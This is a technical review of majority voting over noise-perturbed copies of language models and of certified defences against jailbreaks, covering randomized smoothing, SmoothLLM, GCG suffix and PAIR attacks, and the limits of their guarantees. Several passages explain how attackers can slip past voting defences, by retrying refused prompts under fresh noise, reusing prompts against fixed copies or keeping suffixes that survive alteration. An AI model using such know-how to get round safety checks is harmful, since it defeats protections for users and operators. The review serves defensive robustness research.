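# Majority Voting over Internally Perturbed Copies of a Language Model: Reliability, Certified Robustness and Rare Failures

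## How perturbed copies of one model are made and polled

Majority voting over perturbed copies draws one answer from many slightly altered versions of the same language model. An operator makes each version, called a perturbed copy, by adding small changes to the numbers inside a trained base model. The operator then gives every copy the same prompt and returns the answer that most of them give. The method draws on two older practices. Statisticians pool the votes of several models, called an ensemble, because separate models tend to make different mistakes. Researchers in image recognition use randomized smoothing, in which they classify many noisy versions of a picture and keep the most common label. They can then prove that no sufficiently small alteration of the picture would change that label.

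With language models, the hope is that voting will remove errors of fact and reasoning and make it harder for users to talk the model into harmful answers. How reasonable these hopes are depends a good deal on where the noise is added, how long it lasts and what the vote counts.

### Where noise can enter

Suppose a user asks how many bolts of cloth a robe needs if it takes two of blue fibre and half as much white. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (32 in a small model such as Llama-2-7B), and each layer multiplies its input by large tables of learned numbers called weights. The intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary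 a score, called a logit. The program then picks the next token, either by taking the one with the highest score (greedy decoding) or by choosing at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the computation again, until it picks a marker that ends the reply.

Noise can be added at each stage of a model's processing, starting with the prompt. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomly inserts or replaces a set percentage of the prompt's characters, so its "copies" are one unaltered model reading several damaged prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) points out that such schemes need no access to the model's parameters. They therefore work on any model that answers queries. Adding noise at later stages generally requires control of the model. *Smoothed Embeddings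 for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) adds it to the embeddings of the user's text but not to those of the operator's instructions, because an attacker cannot change those instructions.

A model can be perturbed in its activations, weights or logits. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, add random numbers between 0 and 0.07 to the activations in roughly the top third of Llama-2-7B's layers. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add a Gaussian (bell-curve) random number to every weight in the model. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, leave the network unchanged and add a random bonus or penalty to each vocabulary token's logit before greedy decoding.

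### How long the noise lasts

Ordinary sampling is already a form of noise, and the shortest-lived, since the noise changes at every token. Dufour and colleagues give the standard proof that sampling at temperature T is exactly equivalent to adding fresh random numbers from a Gumbel distribution of scale T to the logits at every token and choosing the token with the highest score. Liu and colleagues draw their noise once per answer, hold it constant across all tokens and all the chosen layers, and then discard it. Gan and Isola use permanent noise, defining each copy by a random seed and a noise scale, so anyone with those two numbers can rebuild the copy and ask it a new question.

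If each copy's perturbation stays fixed across questions, the best copies can be selected before the vote. Gan and Isola try up to 5,000 copies on a small set of examples, keep the best 50 and take a vote among them, a procedure that Dufour and colleagues call perturb-select-vote. Selection doesn't help when perturbations are drawn afresh for each question, because the draws that did well on the examples are not reused. Dufour and colleagues prove that the "selected" vote then has the same distribution as an unselected one.

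Keeping the noise fixed can also change which answer wins. Dufour and colleagues give an example in which a model must choose between tokens A and B twice, and the right answer is "AB". The logits slightly favour the right token each time. With fresh noise for each choice, the two choices are independent and "AB" is the most common result, at 36%. With one fixed draw, a copy whose noise favours A favours it both times. "AB" falls to 20%, while "AA" and "BB" rise to 40% each, so a vote over many copies gives a wrong answer. If the right answer were "AA", fixed noise would help.

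A fixed set of copies that decode greedily gives the same verdict on the same prompt every time, so an attacker who finds a prompt that gets through can keep reusing it. If the system draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can keep resubmitting a refused prompt, since it may get through on a later draw.

Random noise also differs from a steering vector, a fixed direction that an operator adds to the activations to shift behaviour. Noise centred on zero scatters the copies around the base model, but a steering vector shared by all the copies shifts them all in the same direction, so voting cannot average it out. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write steering as x + αv, where x is the activation at one layer, v is a vector of length one and α is the strength, set at between 0.25 and 2 times the average size of the activations. Some of their vectors are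 random directions, and others come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that picks out directions matching recognisable concepts.

### Why noise in the weights is noise in the activations

These entry points have more in common than they seem to. Take one linear layer with input a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Its j-th output is

bⱼ = a₁w₁ⱼ + … + aₙwₙⱼ + cⱼ,

where the w's are weights and cⱼ is the bias, a learned constant. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The output changes by a₁ε₁ⱼ + … + aₙεₙⱼ, where the ε's are the noise terms. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian, and its variance is σ²(a₁² + … + aₙ²). So the output receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the norm, or length, of the input. For the input (3, 4), of length 5, weight noise of 0.01 becomes output noise of 0.05, and doubling the input doubles the noise.

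Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, used this identity to speed up training. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, they could draw a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. They drew new noise for each example, whereas a perturbed copy keeps the same weight noise for every input. Two inputs that point in similar directions therefore receive nearly the same disturbance, while two at right angles receive unrelated ones. The dependence on length also matters for proofs, because the basic smoothing theorem assumes noise of a known, constant size.

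The equivalence is immediate for the bias, because adding a number to cⱼ adds the same number to bⱼ. Liu and colleagues rely on this when they treat activation noise as a way of sampling slightly different models, and they argue that weight noise has a similar effect. In that argument, however, they add one shared random number to all the weights feeding a given output, rather than an independent number to each. The resulting shift is proportional to the sum of the inputs, which they assume stays about the same from one input to the next. For the input (3, −3), shared noise cancels completely, whereas independent draws produce noise of about 4.2σ.

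Whatever its origin, internal noise affects the reply only by changing the logits. Dufour and colleagues perturbed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and examined the positions in a fixed text where the top-scoring token changed. At the noise scale they use (0.001), a linear approximation of the change in logits predicted the new top token in 89.7% of cases. At six times that scale, it was right in only 25.3%. Small weight noise is therefore close to a structured form of logit noise, at least for one token at a time, but small discrepancies can compound over a whole reply.

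### Turning text into votes

Two copies rarely produce the same paragraph, so voting requires reducing each reply to an item that software can count. This is easy for arithmetic. Liu and colleagues prompt the model with examples that end with "The answer is", then extract whatever follows and compare the strings. For short free-form answers, they group replies that mean the same thing. Essays and open-ended advice contain no comparable item to count, a limit that Dufour and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

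For harmful requests, researchers usually count labels, "refused" or "complied". Korznikov and colleagues define refusal behaviour as a choice between complying with a harmful request and rejecting it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a prompt that a user writes to get round restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusals. Researchers label the replies by searching for a telltale opening phrase, by asking people, or by asking a second model, the judge. Korznikov and colleagues count incoherent replies as safe. This is sensible if the worry is usable instructions for a bomb, but it also means that noise strong enough to reduce a copy to gibberish improves its safety score.

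These labels give two rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of replies to harmful requests, disguised or not, that comply. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that attack success rates from different studies often cannot be compared. One study may allow a single attempt per request while another picks the best of many, the requests differ, and the judge often poorly approximates the standard people care about.

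Hase and colleagues vote on tokens instead of labels. At each step, each of ten noisy versions of the prompt yields a candidate next token, and the most common candidate is added to all ten. After 20 tokens, the unperturbed model writes the rest of the reply. Voting on only the opening works because the way a reply begins, such as with "Sure, here is" or an apology, usually indicates whether the rest will comply or refuse.

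### Five copies, two prompts

Liu and colleagues print three sampled replies to the robe question. Two correctly calculate half of two as one and give the answer 3. The third doubles instead of halving and gives 4. If we add two hypothetical copies that answer 3 and 2, there are three votes for 3, one for 4 and one for 2, so a majority vote returns 3. The vote margin is the winner's share minus the runner-up's, which here is 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points.

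Suppose a user asks the same five copies for help with a fraud, and three refuse while two comply. The margin is only 20 points, and the outcome depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | Robe question | Fraud request |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: return what most copies give | 3 | Refuses |
| Threshold: comply if more than 30% of copies comply | Does not apply | Complies |
| Refuse if any copy refuses | Does not apply | Refuses |
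| Unanimity: answer only if all copies agree | No answer | No answer |
| Abstention: no answer below 80% agreement | No answer | No answer |

Robey and colleagues cover several of these rules with one number, γ. Their system complies only if the share of complying copies exceeds γ. Setting γ to one half gives a majority vote in which a tie counts as a refusal. If γ is just under 1, the system refuses when any copy refuses, and if γ is 0, it complies when any copy complies. The system then returns a randomly chosen reply from the winning side, so the vote decides whether the reply complies but not how it is worded.

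Averaging probabilities differs from voting, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their guarantees separately. Suppose the three refusing copies each assign a 45% probability to complying, and the other two assign 95%. The vote is three to two for refusal, but the average is 65%, which favours complying because the other two copies are much further from 50%.

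### Two expectations

In the robe example, the errors scatter, one to 4 and one to 2, while the correct answers agree on 3. If noise makes the copies err independently, and each is right more often than not, adding copies makes the majority vote wrong less often. Repeated sampling from a single model provides some support for this. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of safety questions, reports that majority voting raised the average score of 18 of 20 models. Scores barely changed for models whose answers hardly varied, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell slightly for one weak and erratic model, a version of Vicuna-13B.

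The pessimistic view is that perturbed copies are likely to make the same mistakes because they share all their training. *AutoRISE* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, uses three judge models from different families and argues that two of them are unlikely to make the same mistake, since they do not share training. With perturbed copies, if the base model learned to comply with some disguised request, most of the copies probably did too, and the vote will comply as well. Adding copies does not help, because a larger vote only makes the most frequent answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right. Such a failure is also harder to spot than a single model's error, since five copies agreeing on a harmful reply look like confidence. If only one copy in five complies, the vote records a refusal, and an operator who logs only the final verdict will not see the weakness.

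## Proof: what smoothing guarantees when the noise is inside the model

In image recognition, randomized smoothing adds noise to the image, which is also what an attacker alters. Adding the noise inside a language model instead changes what the proof of stability covers and removes most of the protection against altered prompts.

### The basic theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier that turns a list of numbers into a label. From it they build a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the original would most often give if one added independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the input. Call the probability of the most common label p_A and that of the runner-up p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every altered input that lies closer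 to the original than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. Distance means ordinary straight-line length, found by squaring the change in each number, adding the squares and taking the square root. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose the five copies' vote shares on the robe question and the fraud request were the true probabilities, the noise were in the input and σ were 0.5. The formula would then give the robe question, with 60% for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, a radius of 0.27. It would give the fraud request, at 60% to 40%, a radius of only 0.13. The winning share is the same in both cases, but the fraud request has a smaller radius because its runner-up has a larger share.

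The theorem is easiest to understand with two labels, A and B. The noisy versions of an input can be pictured as a round cloud, and altering the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. If we know only that the classifier answers A on a share p_A of the original cloud, the worst case is a classifier that answers A up to a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift and B everywhere beyond it. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on the best possible statistical test. Before the shift, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations ahead of the cloud's centre. Afterwards, it is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ ahead. Label A keeps its majority as long as that number is positive, so the vote is safe for any d below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the formula above with p_B = 1 − p_A.

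The same wall shows that nobody can improve the result without knowing more about the classifier, because for any alteration longer than R, some classifier with exactly the same vote shares changes its answer. But the theorem assumes nothing about the classifier's design, which makes it attractive for networks too large to analyse in any other way.

### How many votes a proof needs

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so an operator has to estimate it by running noisy copies and counting votes. If the true probability of label A were p, then n copies would all vote for A with probability pⁿ. When all n copies do vote for A, the operator can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n), the value of p at which a unanimous vote would happen one time in a thousand. The table gives the results for σ = 0.5 when every vote agrees, which is the most favourable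 case.

| Copies, all agreeing | Proved lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.251 | None |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.9 |

At this confidence level, five unanimous copies cannot rule out that A is a minority answer, and ten barely can. Beyond a hundred, each further increase in the radius takes many more copies. Cohen and colleagues put the number of samples needed to certify a radius of 4σ at roughly 100,000. Dissent also shrinks the radius sharply, from 1.23 to about 0.56 if 100 of 1,000 copies vote the other way.

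Answering is much faster than certifying. In their tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture with 100,000 samples, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100. Their procedure abstains when the leading label is not clearly ahead, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who finds an alteration that splits the votes almost evenly can make the system abstain most of the time, even if the alteration is within the certified radius, because the radius only protects against a change to a different answer.

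In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how long certification takes on LLaVA 1.6, a language model that also reads images. They paired harmful requests with a picture and added noise of σ = 0.5 to the picture but not the text. A second model then labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. A hundred samples gave about 60% of the radius that a thousand gave, which matches the ratio in the table. On four A100 graphics processors, a hundred samples took 2.8 seconds and a thousand took around 38. Computing time alone therefore does not rule out certificates for models of this kind, but these certificates cover only changes to the picture.

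### From activations back to the prompt

The "input" in the theorem is whatever receives the noise, which could be pixels, activations or weights. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* presents the method in this general form and applies it to the labels of training examples, to guarantee robustness against someone flipping those labels.

That 2020 paper adds noise to the labels, so its guarantee covers altered labels. By the same logic, adding noise to a language model's activations gives a guarantee against changed activations. A jailbreak changes the prompt, so the operator also has to prove a limit on how far a change in the prompt can move the activations.

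Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, worked out this step for image classifiers. Their method, PixelDP, borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics so that changing one person's record barely changes the distribution of results. They treat pixels as the records and add noise after one of the network's early layers. Everything before the noise has a sensitivity Δ, the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. To protect against alterations of length L, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of

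σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε,

where ε and δ set how much the distribution of outputs may shift. With σ, ε and δ fixed, doubling the magnification halves the length of alteration that the noise covers.

The same division applies to the sharper theorem. If the vote is stable for activation changes shorter than R, and the early layers magnify distances by at most Δ, then the vote is stable for input changes shorter than R/Δ. If Δ is 10, a radius of 0.75 in the activations becomes 0.075 at the input. The simple bound for several layers in a row is the product of their factors, so three layers with a factor of 10 each reduce the radius to 0.00075. Lecuyer and colleagues found that combining bounds in this way gives looser and looser estimates, and they recommend adding the noise early. They also had to constrain the early layers during training, because otherwise training would increase the magnification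 until the noise was too small relative to the signal to matter, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

With those precautions, Lecuyer and colleagues placed a small noisy network in front of Inception, a large image classifier. They certified 60% accuracy on ImageNet against small alterations, of length up to 0.1 with pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 8.5 percentage points.

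Work on activation noise in language models has not taken such precautions. Liu and colleagues, who claim no certificate, add noise after about twenty layers. Even if someone proved that each of those layers at most doubles distances, the combined factor would be about a million. The theorem also requires independent noise in every activation, but their noise is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's activations from another's removes it, so later layers can still recover the differences between tokens exactly. Finally, the noise never exceeds 0.07. If a new prompt moves any single activation by more than that, the activation's old and new ranges of noisy values do not overlap, and the new vote shares cannot be bounded from the old ones.

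Testing thousands of pairs of similar prompts and recording the largest magnification doesn't solve the problem, because an untested pair may have a larger one. Narek Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, notes that in sampled estimates generally, the largest observed ratio never exceeds the true constant. Dividing by the observed ratio could therefore overstate the radius.

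### Why one token is a large step

When noise is added to the embeddings, only the lookup table comes before it, so there are no layers to account for. But an attacker can change an embedding only by replacing its token with another. This moves the embedding to the new token's entry in the table, so the attacker cannot change it by just a small amount.

*CERT-ED* (2024) examines how this affects Text-CRS, a certification method that adds Gaussian noise to word embeddings and shuffles the word order. A Text-CRS certificate for inserted words limits both the total change in the embeddings and the total distance that words move in the sequence. The embedding limit is smaller than the largest distance between two words' embeddings, so the certificate does not cover every insertion of even a single word. The movement limit is more restrictive because it can never exceed the length of the sequence.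 Inserting a word at the front of a ten-word sequence moves nine words by one place each, which the method counts as a total movement of 18, above the maximum of 10. For any sequence longer than two words, the certificate therefore covers no insertions or deletions when they are counted as edits to the text.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AdaptDel* that certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover edits of any size. A partial exception is swapping one token for another in place, which a certificate could cover if the two tokens' embeddings lie within the radius of each other. But jailbreak writers don't restrict themselves to near-synonyms, and most jailbreaks add or rewrite whole sentences.

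Images are different because an attacker can change every pixel slightly, so the certificates of Seferis and colleagues are meaningful for LLaVA's pictures. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that separate certificates for the image and the text do not, in general, protect against an attacker who changes both. Each certificate assumes that the other channel is unchanged, and two changes that are each within their limit can together overturn the vote. For example, if 80% of noisy votes go to the winner, the vote is safe up to 0.84σ. Moving each of two noisy channels by 0.8σ gives a combined distance of 1.13σ, which exceeds that limit. Delattre and colleagues instead derive a joint certificate, with one limit on changed tokens and another on the change to the image. Separate certificates may also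 be insufficient for anyone who adds noise to both the prompt and the model.

### What noise in the weights certifies

Adding noise to a model's weights can certify it against changes to those weights. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, use this to protect a watermark. They train an image classifier to give prearranged wrong labels to a secret set of trigger pictures, so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. A thief may try to erase the watermark by training the network further. To check for the watermark, the owner makes many noisy copies of the suspect network and takes their median accuracy on the trigger pictures.

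The guarantee uses a version of the moving cloud argument. If the thief moves the weights by less than a distance d, the median accuracy cannot fall below a certain percentile of the accuracies the owner measured before the theft. For σ = 1 and d = 1, this is the 16th percentile. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the best watermark had a guaranteed accuracy of 100% up to a distance of 0.6, 51% at 1 and 5% at 1.2.

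A thief can move the weights much further than these distances. Bansal and colleagues estimate that further training would move them out of the certified region within 0.03 to 0.3 of one pass through the data. In practice, the watermark lasted much longer than the proof guarantees. After 50 passes of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the median accuracy on the triggers was still 100%, although a stronger attack with added regularisation removed the watermark completely.

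In this proof, only the weights change and the trigger pictures stay fixed. A user attacking a chatbot changes the prompt, not the weights. A certificate for the weights would help an operator worried about tampering or about rounding errors when compressing the model, but it does not apply to jailbreaks.

Weight noise acts as activation noise, but its size varies with the layer's input, which the basic theorem does not allow. Suppose a layer has 4,096 outputs, the width of Llama-2-7B, and a second prompt produces activations that point the same way but are 10% longer, so the noise is also 10% larger. From 4,096 noise samples, later layers could in principle estimate the noise level to within about 1%. The two distributions of noisy activations therefore hardly overlap, and the votes on one prompt prove almost nothing about the other. Language models rescale their activations before many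 layers, which reduces these differences in length. Huang and colleagues also credit Súkeník and colleagues with certificates for Gaussian noise that varies with the input. But any such proof would still need a limit on how far a change in the prompt can move the activations.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, come closest to a theorem about perturbed copies facing altered inputs. Their classifier takes a majority vote over Gaussian noise in both the weights and the input. Other certificates concern one input at a time, while theirs concerns the error rate on new examples. With high probability, the error rate under any alteration within a certified radius is at most

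(error on the training examples, counting narrow wins as errors) + (a penalty that shrinks as the training set grows).

Both the penalty and the radius depend partly on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, so this is the magnification problem again. Jin and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its spectral norms small, and they report better certified robustness with little extra computing time.

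Their result shows that a vote over noisy weights can be part of a guarantee about inputs, if the inputs are noisy too and the layers stretch distances only slightly. But the theorem covers plain feedforward networks with two labels, which are much simpler than a chatbot, and its bound involves the product of the spectral norms of all layers. The theorem also assumes that new examples resemble the training data, whereas a jailbreak author looks for prompts that don't.

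### Fixed and selected copies

The smoothing theorem describes an ideal vote over all possible noise, and the sampling argument shows that fresh random draws estimate that vote well. That argument does not cover a fixed set of copies. Fifty stored copies and their vote amount to one large deterministic network, and an attacker can search for a prompt that defeats those fifty in particular. Such a prompt may exist even if it would fail against nearly all other draws of the noise. PixelDP avoids this problem by drawing new noise for each prediction.

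A large enough fixed set of copies could track the ideal vote on every prompt an attacker could produce. An attacker who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible additions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far random averages stray from their expected values, about 11,000 randomly drawn copies would keep the vote share within 10 percentage points of its ideal value for all of these additions at once, with 99.9% confidence. For 50 copies, the inequality gives no bound. Even with 11,000 copies, the operator would need a proof that the ideal vote resists changes to the prompt.

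The proof also does not cover copies selected by score. When Gan and Isola keep only the best-scoring copies, those copies are no longer random draws from a Gaussian. Their vote shares estimate p_A for a different, unknown distribution, to which the radius formula does not apply. The selected copies may well be more accurate.

Maloyan's thesis proves a different result that does apply to fixed sets. For an odd number of models, the majority vote is constant throughout a neighbourhood of inputs around a prompt if more than half of the models each give a constant verdict there and that verdict is the same for all of them. With five copies, if three refuse every input in the neighbourhood, the majority vote is always to refuse, whatever the other two do. The proof only counts votes and needs no assumption about noise, so the result still holds when the copies are selected.

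Applying the theorem requires a proof that each of the three copies is stable, which is the problem that smoothing was supposed to avoid. Seeing all three refuse the original prompt is not enough. The theorem also does not account for diversity among the copies. Suppose each of five copies has one jailbreak that works on it, and the five jailbreaks are all different. No copy is stable, so the theorem does not apply, yet the majority refuses every time. Voting helps most in this situation. In practice, the theorem would mainly certify cases where voting adds little, because any one of the stable copies would have done as well alone.

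The thesis includes a limit on vulnerability to attacks that stay within a small distance of the original input. It explicitly excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, which change the input by more than that.

### How the radius shrinks in high dimensions

Cohen and colleagues' formula has no term for the number of dimensions, but the more dimensions there are, the less every number can change at once within a given radius. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. It does not cover changing every number by one step, because the total change then has a length of 1.5. At a radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 37%.

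The noise is far longer than the alterations it covers. With σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector for such a picture has a length of about 194. Almost all of it is perpendicular to whatever direction the attacker chooses, and the proof uses only the component along that direction, which is about 0.5. A model can therefore withstand very large random disturbances and still have a small certified radius.

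The imbalance is more extreme for weights. Dufour and colleagues use a noise scale of 0.001 on a model with 7 billion weights, so a typical copy is at a distance of about 84 from the base model. If 1,000 such copies all agreed, the certificate would cover weight changes up to a length of 0.0025. For activations, a 100-token prompt has 409,600 numbers at the width of Llama-2-7B. A radius of 0.75 spread evenly over all of them allows a change of 0.0012 in each. Lecuyer and colleagues found the same effect when they limited the largest change to any single number instead of the total length of the change. One of their bounds then grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and they concluded that a practical defence would need tighter bounds.

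More noise would give a larger certified radius if the model could tolerate it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a larger image can take more noise before its subject becomes unrecognisable. Wide activations may contain similar redundancy, but that needs testing, and models usually need training to tolerate noise. In PixelDP, leaving the noise out of training reduced certified accuracy to nearly zero. The language-model experiments perturb models that were not trained to withstand the noise.

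### Stable and wrong

The theorem certifies whichever answer wins the vote, even a harmful one. If 95% of noisy runs comply with a harmful request and σ = 0.5, compliance is certified out to a radius of 0.82. A model that complied with everything would have an unlimited certified radius. Seferis and colleagues could not certify a harmless reply to one of their harmful requests because most of the noisy runs gave harmful replies.

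Researchers in image recognition deal with this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and provably stable. Computing it requires knowing the correct answers. An operator can learn from it how often the system is right on a test set, but can't tell from the radius whether the stable answer to a new prompt is correct.

With language models, a judge has to turn each reply into a vote, and its errors can invalidate the certificate. Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if the judge errs less than half the time, but their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in both directions. If a judge instead passed 30% of harmful replies as harmless and never made the opposite mistake, a model that gives harmful replies half the time would appear harmless 65% of the time. The operator would then certify a harmless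 majority that does not exist. Counting incoherent replies as harmless has a similar effect, because enough noise will then give a useless model a large certified radius.

The operator can also move the threshold. Delattre and colleagues study safety filters that flag a request as unsafe when the share of noisy votes for "unsafe" exceeds a level τ, which can be well below one half. If a share p of the votes flag the request, the certified radius for the "unsafe" verdict is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With σ = 0.5 and 60% of votes for "unsafe", lowering τ from 50% to 10% increases the radius from 0.13 to 0.77. It also causes more false alarms, because the filter now flags any harmless request that gets more than 10% of votes for "unsafe". The filter still misses harmful requests that too few copies flag. If 98% of the copies vote "safe" on a disguised harmful request, the filter passes it, and by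 the same formula the "safe" verdict has a certified radius of 0.39.

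## Proof: guarantees for language models against jailbreaks

Most researchers who want a guarantee against jailbreaks add noise to the prompt, because that is what an attacker changes. Edits to a prompt can also be measured by counting characters or tokens, without tracing their effect through the model's layers. A certificate for a vote over internally perturbed copies would have to be at least as strong as these prompt-based guarantees. Most of them are weaker than the word "certified" suggests, because they cover a narrow set of edits or assume that the attack behaves in a particular way.

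### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues first posted SmoothLLM in October 2023, mainly as a defence against GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG uses a model's own gradients to search for a suffix, a near-gibberish string that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut the attack success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM exploits this by running the model on N randomly altered copies of the prompt, having a judge label the replies, and returning a reply that has the majority label.

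The system does not detect whether a prompt contains a suffix, so it alters characters throughout the prompt. It also has no separate rule for refusing, so if most of the altered copies still get harmful replies, it returns one of those replies.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open chatbots of 2023. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies and randomly replaced characters in them, both rates fell below 1%. With only two copies and 10% of their characters replaced, the rates were 13.9% and 3.1%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

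More noise sometimes raised the measured attack success rate, as it did when Robey and colleagues altered 20% of the characters and used only a few copies. The model often responded that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count that response as a jailbreak.

Altered characters also make ordinary questions harder to read. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest answering the unaltered prompt unless every copy produces a jailbreak. They report similar robustness for this variant, but that is hard to reconcile with their description of it, because the alterations usually break an attack in at least one copy, and the system would then return the model's reply to the unaltered attack.

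### The "k-unstable" certificate

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change and works whenever fewer do. They assume, but do not prove, that the attack's suffix is k-unstable. Given this assumption, the probability that SmoothLLM resists the attack follows from two standard counts.

Suppose a prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the system alters M of them. The probability that exactly i of the altered characters fall in the suffix is

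C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (The original paper prints C(M, i) as the first factor, which is a slip.) Adding up this expression for every i from k upwards gives α, the probability that one copy resists. This ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.

The copies are independent draws, so the number that resist follows a binomial distribution. A tie counts as a refusal, so the vote resists with probability

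Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 to N.

If SmoothLLM alters 10% of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, it changes 24 characters, on average 10 of them in the suffix. With k = 8, each copy has an 86.3% chance of resisting. A vote of ten copies fails only if at least six comply, which happens 0.085% of the time, or about once in 1,200 attempts.

### Attacks that fade gradually

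Attacks do not switch off at a fixed number of characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured this with GCG and PAIR on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, starting from 500 harmful prompts. Attack success declined gradually as more of the suffix changed, and it did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, their fitted curve for the success rate after k changes is

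0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives about 15% after two changes and 4.4% after six, and it never drops below 1.3%. When the changed characters form one continuous block, the fitted curve levels off at 4.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if, after at least k changes, the jailbreak still works with a probability of at most ε. In the calculation above, this multiplies α, the probability that one copy resists, by 1 − ε. With ε = 5%, α falls from 86.3% to 82.0%, and the vote's failure rate more than quadruples, from 0.085% to 0.37%, which is still low. If ε exceeded 42%, the formula could no longer guarantee that most copies resist.

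I worry more about the estimate of ε. It is defined for a single suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from the average success rate over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the alterations, in which case the vote fails 0.37% of the time. It could also mean that 5% of the suffixes survive every alteration and the others survive almost none. The vote would then fail on about 5% of attacks regardless of the number of copies, and an attacker who could test suffixes would keep the ones that work.

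The calculated guarantee depends heavily on this estimate, as their worked recipe shows. For an organisation that wants to resist 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, they recommend k = 6, ε = 5% and ten copies. By their formula, two copies would already resist more than 99%. The other eight add little to the calculated guarantee and don't help against a suffix that survives most alterations.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) seeks a more general theory for evaluating any defence that smooths over altered prompts. Its own defence also needs only query access to the model.

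### Hiding tokens

A certificate that holds for every attack within a limit, fragile or not, needs a different argument. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers one for a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method keeps the operator's instructions and formatting intact but shows the model only a random selection of the user's tokens. It hides the others by blocking the model's attention to them, so the visible tokens keep their places in the sequence. Each partial view produces a vote to refuse or comply.

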